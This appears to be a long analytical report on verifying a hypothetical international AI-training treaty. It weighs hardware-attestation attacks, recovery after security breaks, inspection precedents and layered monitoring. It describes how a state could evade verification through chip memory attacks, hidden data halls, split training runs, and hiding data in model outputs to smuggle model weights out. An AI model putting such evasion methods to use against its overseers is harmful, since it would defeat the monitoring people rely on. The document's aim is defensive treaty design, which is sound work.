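Premise 1 is almost certainly true. Van Schaik and colleagues describe "a wealth of" research on attacks against Intel's processors. Among hardware attacks on TEEs, they cite 12 papers about SGX, 7 about AMD's SEV and 3 about TrustZone, a TEE from the British chip designer Arm that most smartphones contain. Their survey is about SGX, so the list probably overrepresents it, but few specialists would dispute the order.

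Premise 2 is also sound, as OpenSSL's experience in 2026 showed. The conclusion depends mostly on premise 3, and proving that would take years of work on the less popular products. The recent evidence mostly supports it. When researchers studied AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, they forged attestations on one and took full control of protected machines on the other. The conclusion is therefore plausible.

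This argument does not help state A much, however, because it compares SGX with other TEEs, and A needs to know whether any TEE would stop B. If the others turn out to be as weak as SGX, A should trust them less without trusting SGX any more.

The complaint also does not apply to the most serious weakness. TDX, SEV-SNP and Intel's server version of SGX all lack a full freshness check on memory against someone with physical access. Scrutiny revealed the consequences of this gap, but the designers left the check out, so the gap would exist even if nobody had published an attack. Intel disclosed the gap in 2021, so A could have learned of it without counting attacks.

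Because the omission recurs, A should not treat the three products as three independent chances of success. Buying half the chips from Intel and half from AMD would not protect A against an attack that works on both.

Scrutiny bias matters even less against a state. B can pay its own laboratory to study whichever chip the treaty uses, however little academics have published about it. An obscure chip might have no published breaks when A and B sign, but B's engineers could start work on it the next day. A should not prefer an unexamined chip to SGX merely because nobody has broken it yet.

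### How the ranking changes

The correction moves some mechanisms up or down, and for others it mainly reduces A's confidence.

| Mechanism | Impression from the raw record | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Server TEEs in the adversary's hands | Very poor | Still very poor, because the weakness is in the published design |
| Server TEEs against software attacks | Poor | Poor, but perhaps no worse than less-studied chips |
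| Sealed security modules | Very good | Probably good, but few outsiders have had one to attack |
| Long-studied ciphers with full-length keys | Very good | Very good, since many people tried to break them and would have gained by publishing |
| Zero-knowledge circuits | Mixed | Less certain, since the proofs can hide the evidence of an attack |
| Inspection of declared, countable objects | Very good | Good, on the strength of a few real tests |
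| Inspection for undeclared activity | Poor | Probably somewhat worse, since the uncounted failures belong here |

Long-studied ciphers rank highest because, after so much scrutiny, the lack of reported breaks is evidence that they are secure. Inspections lose some of their apparent lead over chips but don't rank last, because scrutiny bias weakens the evidence from their good record but doesn't turn it into evidence of failure.

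No correction to the historical record can reveal how many violations stayed secret, or how a regime would have coped with a state that had more to gain from cheating. A could learn some of this by running tests. A and B could ask a third party to plant violations, such as an unregistered server in a hall or a falsified log, without telling the inspectors. Because A would know exactly how many violations were planted, it could measure the detection rate. If the inspectors found 18 of 20, the rate would be 90 percent, with a confidence interval of about 68 to 99 percent. But the third party can plant only the tricks it has thought of. If it learned them from the same manuals as the inspectors, the test would overstate the detection rate, for the same reason that two teams using the same tool underestimate the number of flaws.

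## Planning recovery after a break

Any mechanism A chooses could break during a five-year treaty, even one that passed every test beforehand. A therefore needs to know how long it would be exposed and what it could do in the meantime. The exposure window runs from the moment a weakness becomes usable until the fix is in force everywhere it matters, and has four parts:

- Undetected use: somebody could exploit the weakness, and the defenders do not know about it.
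- Time to a fix: the defenders know, but no repair exists yet.
- Time to install: the repair exists, but some of the machines or places that need it do not have it.
- Time to re-establish trust: the Verifier cannot yet tell a sound machine from a compromised one, perhaps because somebody still has to replace the keys.

The parts can overlap, and the examples below give only a rough idea of their length.

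| | Possible undetected use | Time to a fix | Time to install | Time to re-establish trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel's SGX | Over 2 years (Foreshadow) | 3 to 6 months (Foreshadow) | 52 days for half of a typical maker's products | 4 to 5 months after publication (ÆPIC Leak) |
| Web certificates after Heartbleed | 2 years | 17 days | About 3 weeks for most sites | Up to 6 years |
| Estonia's identity cards after ROCA | Almost 3 years | 8 weeks from the warning | 5 months | 9 weeks from the warning |
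| Nuclear inspections after Iraq | Almost 10 years | 6 years | 28 years so far | About 6 years in Iraq itself |

Nothing A does after a break can shorten the undetected part, but A can prepare for the other three.

### Why a chip repair is slow

TCB recovery has two steps. Intel changes the processor's microcode, then renews attestation so that repaired machines pass and the others do not.

On the older SGX machines, loading new microcode from the operating system does not restore trust. The processor derives its attestation keys during startup, and they depend on the microcode version loaded by then. If newer microcode is loaded later, Intel's service still rates the machine as out of date. The motherboard's manufacturer therefore has to supply the new microcode in an update to the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer. A bad BIOS update can damage the board, so manufacturers have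 to check each one carefully for every product.

Van Schaik and colleagues measured how long six manufacturers took to fix six SGX vulnerabilities by searching every BIOS update they could find from those companies. The typical manufacturer had released fixes for half of its product lines about 52 days after a vulnerability became public. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. For comparison, the researchers cite a study of ordinary software in which 79 percent of flaws had a fix by the day they became public.

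The 52-day figure understates the delay because it counts only the time until the manufacturer posts the update, which the owner must then install by hand. The calculation also assumes that every product that could get the repair had it by the end of the survey.

Attestation can lag even further behind. ÆPIC Leak and some related flaws became public on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated affected machines as fully trusted, and Intel planned to complete the recovery by 7 March 2023, 210 days after publication. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their results, Intel moved the date to 29 November for some machines, and popular servers and desktops followed in January. An early date locks out every customer who has not yet updated. Intel has since given newer SGX platforms a way to renew their version through the operating system, which should shorten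 the wait.

### The SECRET network and PowerDVD

Every machine in the SECRET network held the same master secret, which had not changed since the network began running private contracts in September 2020. Anyone with a machine that passed attestation could join. The researchers bought a server vulnerable to ÆPIC Leak and joined while Intel still rated such machines as trusted. The network's users had thought they were safe because its instructions called for a type of server hardware that the original attack had not covered.

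The developers first revoked the keys that new machines needed for attestation, so no more could join the network. They then worked with Intel to block the affected processors and moved the network to a new secret. This protected later transactions, but anyone who had copied the old secret could still read the earlier ones, because the encrypted records are public and permanent. If a monitoring system leaked B's secrets, repairing the system would not make them secret again.

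PowerDVD's maker, CyberLink, had a different problem. Many of its customers would not know how to update a BIOS, and some had old processors that could no longer regain full trust. Rather than turn these customers away, CyberLink accepted machines with known flaws. The researchers could therefore use Foreshadow, an attack already several years old, to take attestation keys from an unpatched computer. They advised CyberLink to give small groups of customers different film keys, so that it could cancel a leaked key without cutting everyone off.

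State A would face a harsher version of CyberLink's choice. Rejecting reports from all 10,000 of B's chips might start a diplomatic crisis, while accepting them might let B cheat. A government that has to decide after a break will be tempted to wait for more evidence, so A and B should agree beforehand on when to reject reports.

### Weaknesses that no update can reach

Memory encryption is built into the hardware, and *Poster*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that Intel has indicated it cannot update the encryption in current processors through microcode. Attacks that use an interposer will therefore keep working until owners replace the hardware.

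After TEE.fail, some operators turned to two workarounds. Location checks let users confirm that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre. Lists of approved processors are stricter and include only individual chips known to be on guarded premises. Both workarounds try to keep attackers away from the chip but leave it as weak as before.

A location check would only confirm to A that the chip was in B's hall, and an approved list would help only if A shared control of the building.

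### Heartbleed's leftover certificates

A Google engineer found Heartbleed on 21 March 2014, and OpenSSL released a fix on 7 April. Most website operators installed it quickly, and three weeks later only around a tenth of the affected sites were still vulnerable.

Somebody might already have copied the keys, so each operator also had to get a new certificate with a new key and revoke the old one. A certificate is revoked when its issuer adds it to a public list of certificates that browsers should refuse. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues checked how many operators of the million most popular sites took these steps.

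A study of Heartbleed found 107,712 certificates whose keys might have leaked. By 30 April, operators had replaced 26.7 percent of them and revoked fewer than 13 percent. When operators replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked 60 percent of the time. In 4.1 percent of these replacements, the new certificate used the old key, so replacing it achieved nothing. Some of the unrevoked certificates were valid until 2020.

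People were slow to revoke certificates, and revocations dropped every weekend. The public revocation lists did not cause the delay, since 95 percent of the issuers had updated theirs within the past day. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, thought many administrators had not understood the danger of leaving old certificates valid, and he called the web's security system "ill prepared for handling mass revocations".

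A can avoid much of this because it keeps its own register of B's chips and can remove every key from it in a day. It could also make each registration expire after 30 days unless A renews it, so that a forgotten chip would drop off the register instead of remaining valid as a forgotten web certificate does.

### How Estonia replaced its keys

Estonians use their identity cards to sign contracts and log in to banks and government services. On 30 August 2017, researchers warned the country's Information System Authority (RIA) about ROCA, the flaw in Infineon's key generation. It affected about 800,000 cards in a country of 1.3 million people, according to RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017).

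Estonia could have started sooner. Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Austria had voided certificates because of the same flaw and passed on the information. RIA read the tip but at first decided it did not concern Estonia's cards.

Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that replacing all the cards would have taken at least a year. A faster fix was possible because the chip could also make signatures with elliptic curves, which ROCA did not affect, and because Estonia already had a system for updating cards over the internet, built to correct faulty certificates. On 25 October, 56 days after the warning, engineers released an update that switched the cards to elliptic curves.

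On 3 November the authorities suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards, so the remaining vulnerable cards could no longer be used online. The update system had trouble with the number of users. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reports that the owners of some older cards had to visit an office. Estonians could also identify themselves with a mobile phone, a service that gained 26,000 users.

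By the end of March 2018, people had renewed 494,000 ID cards, 95 percent of those in electronic use, according to RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018). The authorities then permanently revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 others. RIA knew of no abuse, although a signature made with a stolen key would have looked genuine.

Estonia's rules also required the authorities to void all of the roughly 750,000 affected cards if RIA confirmed that somebody had cracked even one, according to the newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna. A rule like this prevents arguments about how to respond, but A should not wait for a confirmed crack, because B would keep a successful one secret. Estonia itself suspended the cards without such proof.

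### Repairing the inspectors' powers

The IAEA's problem after 1991 was partly legal, so it could not issue a new rule the way Intel issues a microcode update. In 1993 it began a reform called Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and two-year schedule. *Iran's Nuclear Policy and the IAEA* (Zak, 2002) traces the reform to Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and to North Korea's refusal of a special inspection in 1993.

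The programme divided its proposals into two groups. Inspectors could adopt some measures under existing agreements, such as wiping surfaces for traces of uranium at places they already visited. Other measures needed new legal powers, and these became the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in May 1997. States that accept it give inspectors three main things:

- More information, including reports on uranium mines, on enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and on the manufacture and export of specialised equipment.
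- Access to any building on a nuclear site, with as little as two hours' notice if inspectors are already there. For most other visits under the Protocol, the notice is 24 hours.
- The right to take environmental samples at more places, including some that the state has not declared as nuclear.

These powers address the failure at Tuwaitha quite directly, but each state had to accept the Protocol separately. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024) shows that it first came into force in Australia, in December 1997. It came into force in most of the countries then in the European Union in April 2004, and in the United States in January 2009. In Iraq, where the failure occurred, it came into force in October 2012, 21 years after the discovery.

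IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the Protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements by 30 June 2025. The list for the end of 2024 has no entry for Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Syria or Venezuela. Staying out does not prove bad intentions. Brazil, for example, objects to turning a voluntary measure into the standard for everyone, according to Hiroshima for Peace. But a state with something to hide can also stay out, or leave. Iran signed the Protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally from January 2016 to February 2021 without bringing it into force.

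The Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq much stronger powers, but they too needed years to rebuild an accurate picture. Baute recalls that the Council expected them to remove or destroy the forbidden nuclear items within 45 days, but that the work took until early 1994. After the staff changed at the end of 1993, only the team's leader had the earlier experience, so the newcomers had to rebuild much of the team's knowledge. The IAEA later kept detailed databases of sites, equipment and people. When inspectors returned in 2002 after four years away, they could address most governments' concerns within three months.

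### Which old evidence survives

A repair protects future reports, but A also has to decide what to do with the old ones. Suppose that on day 400 of the treaty, somebody shows how to extract the attestation key from B's chips. A knows when B signed each report, because the unpredictable number in it rules out an earlier date and A's own log rules out a later one. But A can't tell whether B had already extracted the keys by then, so all 400 days of reports are in doubt.

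Cybernetica says that Estonia's signed documents kept their authenticity because time-stamps could show that people had signed them before the flaw became public. That may satisfy a court in a dispute between two citizens, but it would not satisfy A, because B's intelligence service could have found the flaw years before anyone published it.

A flaw in a proof system also casts doubt on every proof that B made with it. But B could prove the same statements again with a repaired circuit if it had kept the original data. The old commitments would stop B from substituting different data, provided the hash function was still sound. B would have to store the data for as long as the treaty lasts, and the treaty should treat a convenient loss of that data as a violation. Repeating the proofs could take a lot of computing time.

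Evidence from physical samples depends less on the mechanism that failed. Baute calls the analysis of particles from swipe samples one of the most effective tools in nuclear verification. If inspectors store part of a dated sample, another laboratory can test it years later with better instruments, even if cryptographic keys have been compromised. The reliability of the result still depends on the label and the seal, so laboratories in several countries should hold portions.

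A training run leaves no telltale dust in B's hall, but A could ask B to preserve evidence that inspectors can examine later. Each week, B could seal a copy of its logs and partly trained models in a store that both sides guard. Encryption could keep the contents secret until both governments agreed to open them, under conditions fixed in the treaty. After a break, inspectors could then repeat parts of the logged work. B could still store a false log, but it could no longer rewrite that log after learning which flaw A had discovered.

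### Clauses to agree in advance

A and B could put five clauses into the treaty before either knows who will benefit from the first break. The numbers are examples.

1. Fallback inspections: inspectors may enter the hall within 72 hours of a report of a serious flaw and stay until both sides trust the chips again. A keeps a trained team for this purpose, and the team holds at least one full exercise a year.
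2. Spare keys: every chip has a second key that uses a different kind of mathematics, and A registers its public half at the start. This would help against a flaw like ROCA. It would not help if B could extract both keys in the same way, so the chip must also be able to make new keys after a repair, with inspectors present.
3. Replacement hardware: a guarded store holds monitoring modules of a different design for all 1,250 servers. Technicians who fitted 25 a day would need 50 days.
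4. A deadline: if no repair has restored trust within 30 days of the first report, technicians begin fitting the replacements. Changes to the technical rules take effect after a fixed period without a new round of ratification, which would avoid the slow adoption of the Additional Protocol.
5. A rule for the interval: until trust returns, B may run no more than 500 chips in the hall and must switch the others off.

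The fifth clause would be the hardest to negotiate. If the 9,500 idle chips could earn $2 an hour each, B would lose about $24 million in 52 days. A might also be tempted to exaggerate a flaw to hold B back. The rule should therefore apply to both countries' halls if they use the same chips, and an independent panel should decide within a few days whether a flaw is serious enough.

### A 52-day delay and a 90-day run

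Suppose B wants to use its whole hall for a forbidden run of 90 days. At the rate assumed in the original example, that run would need

$$10^4\times 4\times 10^{14}\times 90\times 86{,}400\approx 3.1\times 10^{25}\ \text{operations},$$

about three times the agreed limit. Suppose also that a flaw which lets B forge its reports becomes public, and that every chip has the repair and new keys 52 days later. This is generous, since the 52 days in the SGX survey covered only half of the product lines.

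B can complete 58 percent of the run before the repair if it starts on the day of publication, and all of it if it started at least 38 days earlier. B could also save the partly trained model and wait for another flaw, since two periods of 52 days are enough for the whole run. Van Schaik and colleagues' twelve attacks that called for a repair from Intel appeared within about six years, so a second opportunity during a five-year treaty is quite likely. A should therefore add up the unverified days over the life of the treaty rather than treat each break separately.

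A run exactly at the limit takes only 29 days, so B could finish one and still have 23 days left.

Under the interval rule, 500 chips could perform about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in 52 days, or 9 percent of the limit. Inspectors would not need to know what those chips were computing. If the full hall draws about 10 megawatts, its power use should fall to roughly half a megawatt plus the power for cooling and lighting. A simple meter on the supply cables could measure this drop, and inspectors would check that B had not brought in another cable or a generator.

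The interval may last much longer than 52 days, because it has to begin when A and B hear of the flaw, possibly long before publication. With a seven-month delay like Foreshadow's, it would last about nine months, and B would be unlikely to leave its hall nearly idle for that long. With the deadline and the store of replacement modules, the work would start on day 30 and finish on day 80, regardless of the manufacturer's schedule.

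None of this would stop a run that B began before anyone reported the flaw. In their first week in the hall, inspectors should therefore collect the logs and models that B has not yet sealed, then test a random sample of the stored work. B should keep the sealed copies for all five years, because a store that went back only 90 days could miss most of a run that ended two months before the report.

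## Applying the three records to AI verification

AI verification researchers rarely claim that State A could rely on a chip or a proof today. They disagree mainly about what could provide the missing assurance, and how soon.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. One uses security features built into the AI chips. Two use separate equipment in the data centre, with taps that record traffic between chips and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They think states could eventually confirm compliance in six largely independent ways. But they expect a determined state to get round the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how reliable the human layers are.

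In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably insecure against the most capable states, which they assume might spend billions of dollars on cheating. They argue that access can often replace technology. For example, if a country can't trust the location a chip reports, inspectors can go and look. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford are also fairly optimistic. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), they think governments could verify several kinds of agreement without speculative technology.

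The historical record partly supports the argument about access. But inspectors gained access at Votkinsk through a reciprocal deal and in Iraq through a war, so even verification that needs no speculative technology may depend on diplomacy that might not succeed.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, four include chips that help verify their own use, and four include cryptographic proofs of training. Four set an absolute limit on the size of a training run, from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> operations. The limit in A's treaty, 10<sup>25</sup>, is within this range.

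### Chips that report on themselves

The TEE.fail and DDRop attacks came after Baker and colleagues published, and they strengthen the case for doubting the chips. Intel and AMD consider DDRop, like the earlier attacks, outside their threat models, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. De Meulemeester and colleagues list a government order among the ways an attacker could get the brief physical access that DDRop needs, but B already has that access.

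Ansari considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip for AI governance because its TEE is on the AI chip itself. That is reasonable, but TEE.fail fooled Nvidia's attestation by forging the main processor's attestation. Ansari also warns that if a built-in cipher becomes obsolete, the owner needs new hardware. Replacing the chips in B's hall would cost about $300 million at $30,000 each.

A more promising proposal, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a small secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if somebody opens it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version for checking the chips' locations would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

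FlexHEG designers at least assume a hostile owner, as IBM did with its 4758. But one expert told Baker and colleagues that security researchers had broken every hardware security module they obtained. Funding is also small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, with another $2 million to $10 million expected for hardware-enabled mechanisms in general. A state willing to spend billions could outspend the designers a hundredfold.

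### Recording everything that leaves the hall

A zero-knowledge proof covers only the computation that B submits. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-step method that uses simpler cryptography to make it harder for B to leave computations out.

1. Taps on every cable between the AI chips and the outside world hash the data passing through. A receives only the hashes.
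2. A later picks some hashes at random, and B has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
3. The facility repeats the computation and checks that it gives the recorded result.

If B had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96 percent chance of exposing at least one false record.

The design does not require A and B to trust the same processor. Optical splitters copy the light in each fibre, so B can confirm that A receives only hashes, and A can confirm that B has not altered them. This avoids a problem described by Ilhan and colleagues (2026), cited in the paper, who found that no single technique gives enough assurance that a chip is free of hidden changes when the adversary is highly capable.

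B could still hide data in a language model's answers. The answers vary slightly because of rounding, so a checker has to tolerate some variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of one). In a data centre with 200,000 busy chips, that is enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. In B's hall, with a twentieth of the chips, it would take about 46 days. Making the computation exactly repeatable could reduce the amount of data B can hide this way.

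Nobody has yet tested the whole device. It also aims only to stop the results of a secret run from leaving the hall, whereas B promised not to carry out the run at all. B could break that promise and keep the resulting model inside.

### Missiles, uranium and models

Governments can count AI chips, as they counted missiles, and new chips should be fairly easy to follow. Iraq could build its main enrichment equipment because no export control list covered it. By contrast, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think governments could track each new chip from the factory to a monitored hall.

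The chips already sold are harder to find. Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite these figures, think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million chips, enough to fill 100 halls like B's, might remain unaccounted for.

Unlike a missile, which is useless in parts, a training run can be split among several small data centres. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 sites. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and they think a state could probably hide a site that size. A government could afford to split the run even if doing so made it 30 percent more expensive.

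At Votkinsk, the treaty worked partly because a banned missile and a permitted one differed by 20 centimetres. A and B could create a similar physical difference in the data centre. Scher and Thiergart discuss dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The slow connections could carry a chatbot's answers but not the much larger flow of data that ordinary training needs. At the speed assumed for B's chips, a single group would reach the limit only after

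$$\frac{10^{25}}{128\times 4\times 10^{14}}\approx 2.0\times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx 6.2\ \text{years},$$

which is longer than the five-year treaty. Inspectors could then look for forbidden cables instead of trying to work out what each rack was computing. B would lose the ability to do larger lawful runs, though, and might not accept that. Researchers are also getting better at training over slow connections, so the protection could weaken.

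Nuclear material is a poor analogy for AI models. If somebody steals 8 kg of plutonium, the plant has 8 kg less, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so accounts of models would not reveal a theft or a secret copy. A can keep accounts of chips and the hours they run, because B can use each hour only once.

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb also stays much the same, whereas the computation needed to train a given AI model falls. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms make training about three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10<sup>25</sup> operations at the start of the treaty would need about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> five years later, and B could train it in 29 days on about 40 chips. The treaty therefore needs a way to lower the limit, although each reduction would make a forbidden run easier to hide.

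Inspected states have always held the objects being inspected. A fuel element gives off the same radiation whoever owns it, but a chip's report depends on keys and software in the owner's possession. This is a good reason to prefer separate instruments that the inspecting party helps to build, like the IAEA's own seals and cameras.

### The failure each proposal could repeat

| Proposal | Past failure | Change that would help |
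|---|---|---|
| Chips that attest to their own work | Server TEEs, whose owners could tap the memory | Share control of the hall, and never rely on attestation alone |
| A sealed processor beside each chip | Certified card terminals that researchers opened up to attack with a paper clip | Pay outside experts to attack samples before the treaty starts |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Zcash's Orchard, where a false proof would have looked valid | Compare the proofs with something B cannot write, such as a power reading |
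| Hashing traffic at the edge of the hall | Russia's 9M729, developed by a company whose factory had no inspectors | Search for untapped cables and unlisted halls |
| Accounting for computation | Large plutonium plants, where a small error can hide several bombs' worth | Measure each hall separately instead of checking a national total |
| A register of chips | Syria's chemical declaration, which had unexplained gaps | Start from the chip makers' sales records |
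| Visits to declared halls | Tuwaitha, with its announced visits and escorted routes | Keep inspectors on site and let them choose the rooms |
| Whistleblower programmes | Curveball's invented laboratories | Act only on information that inspectors can check |

### What three layers are worth

Every proposal in the table has a weakness, so A would want to combine several. Suppose A uses three methods that each catch 70 percent of violations. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss a violation is 0.3<sup>3</sup>, or 2.7 percent.

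Engineers who design safety systems warn against this multiplication. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the particle accelerator at CERN, adds a separate term for a common cause, an event that defeats every barrier at once. If there is a 10 percent chance of such an event, and the three methods otherwise fail independently, the chance of missing a violation becomes

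$$0.10+0.90\times 0.3^{3}\approx 0.124.$$

The common cause accounts for about four fifths of that 12 percent. Raising each method's detection rate from 70 to 90 percent would reduce the total only to about 10 percent. Halving the chance of a common cause would reduce it to 7.6 percent, so A should probably look for shared weaknesses before it buys better sensors.

B would also be looking for them, and has five years to do it. The 10 percent reflects A's doubt about whether B can find and use a shared weakness.

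A shared chip supplier is one plausible common cause. To check B's logs, A would probably want to repeat some of the work on the same type of chip. If the manufacturer had put a backdoor in that type, both the original record and A's check could be wrong. Baker and colleagues suggest also running converted versions of B's programs on hardware that A trusts. Software that imitates the original chip would be far slower, by around 10,000 times according to one expert.

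Separate checks can also fail together because they share a definition. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes a satellite catalogue with two automatic checks, written in different programming languages. They agreed on seven published counts, but three were wrong because both checks relied on the same misinterpretation of the source's status codes. In A's treaty, the chip logs, the proofs and the inspectors could all use the same definition of a "single training run". If that definition allowed B to stop a run just below the limit and continue it under a new name, all three would indicate that B had complied.

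None of the methods installed in a known data hall can detect what happens in a hidden one. Baker and colleagues note that a state that wants to avoid detection will choose the part of the system least likely to catch it.

The human layers also overlap, since interviews and whistleblower programmes depend on the same employees, whom B can select and watch. But Baker and colleagues rightly point out that tampering with chips takes people, any of whom might talk, so the human layers can make a technical failure less likely.

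### Attackers and auditors that use AI

Stronger AI makes flaws in software easier to find. Scher and Thiergart's benchmark is a top state operation comparable to 1,000 people with a budget of up to $1 billion. They suggested in 2024 that, with AI systems as capable as human experts, such an operation might look more like 100,000 workers. The flaws that AI helped to find in OpenSSL and Zcash in 2026 suggest that finding flaws is already getting easier. AI makes less difference to the physical attacks on server memory, since B could already afford them.

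A can use the same tools to search its monitoring software before installing it. This should help most with small programs, which people can also check, and less with flaws built into the chips, which no update can remove. Scher and Thiergart think it is probably futile to design mechanisms now that would withstand AI far beyond human ability.

AI could also serve as an auditor. Baker and colleagues suggest that AI agents might examine B's secrets and then have their memories wiped, which is impossible with human inspectors. But using one AI model for several checks would create another common cause of failure. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an older experiment in which separately written versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. It argues that audits sharing an AI model are worse because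 they have a component in common from the start. If B found an input that misled A's model, the same input might mislead the log check, the code review and the analysis of the power readings.

### State B's data centre, step by step

State A originally claimed that if B broke the limit at any point in the five years, A would have at least a 90 percent chance of learning of it within 14 days. This claim covers only the declared chips, so A needs a second claim about any other chips in B's territory.

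For the declared hall, A should give B's attestations very little weight. A would need inspectors who live on site, its own power meters and traffic taps, and the right to remove servers. It would also need a secure facility where it could rerun samples of B's work.

The arithmetic for sampling the work is the same as for taking away servers. If A picked a random moment on a random chip every 12 days and made B show what the chip was doing, A would have about a 92 percent chance of sampling a forbidden run at least once if the run were spread over one year, and 91 percent if it were spread over all five years. If B used the whole hall for 29 days, A would sample the forbidden work before B passed the limit, and would have 14 days after that to finish checking.

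The calculation assumes that A always recognises a false log. If A recognised only half of them, it would need a sample about every six days. Baker and colleagues describe ways of repeating AI work to check it, but say that a cheat might be able to fake results that pass, and that some of the tests to catch this still need developing. A could not honestly make the 90 percent claim today, though it is plausible for the declared hall after that research and some serious attempts to defeat the equipment.

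Verification could miss a second hall. At the speed assumed for B's chips, 1,000 of them could finish a forbidden run in about 290 days while drawing roughly 1 megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of software that searches satellite images for data centres. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, so it would be hard to spot even if B made no effort to hide it.

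A's second claim would therefore have to be much weaker. If A had a 90 percent chance of catching a run in the declared hall but only a 40 percent chance of catching one in a hidden hall, B would choose the hidden hall, and A's real chance of catching B would be about 40 percent.

An insider or an intelligence agency is most likely to expose a hidden hall. Baker and colleagues counted 85 people whom OpenAI listed as core contributors to GPT-4, one of its earlier models. If each person on a project of that size had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 57 percent. If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew, that chance would be about 10 percent. B could lower both chances by choosing loyal staff. The chip makers' sales records also matter, because 1,000 missing chips are enough for a violation.

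If there is a break in the declared hall, A can use the fallback inspections, replacement modules and limit on running chips that the treaty already sets out. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, as a last resort, cutting power to the whole site, which inspectors could confirm directly. If B expelled the inspectors, A would lose all its on-site methods at once but would know immediately. The treaty should require A and its allies to respond well within 29 days, before B could finish a run.

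Recovery is much harder after a hidden run. Inspectors could seal the second hall and add its chips to the register, but they could not show that B had deleted every copy of the model.
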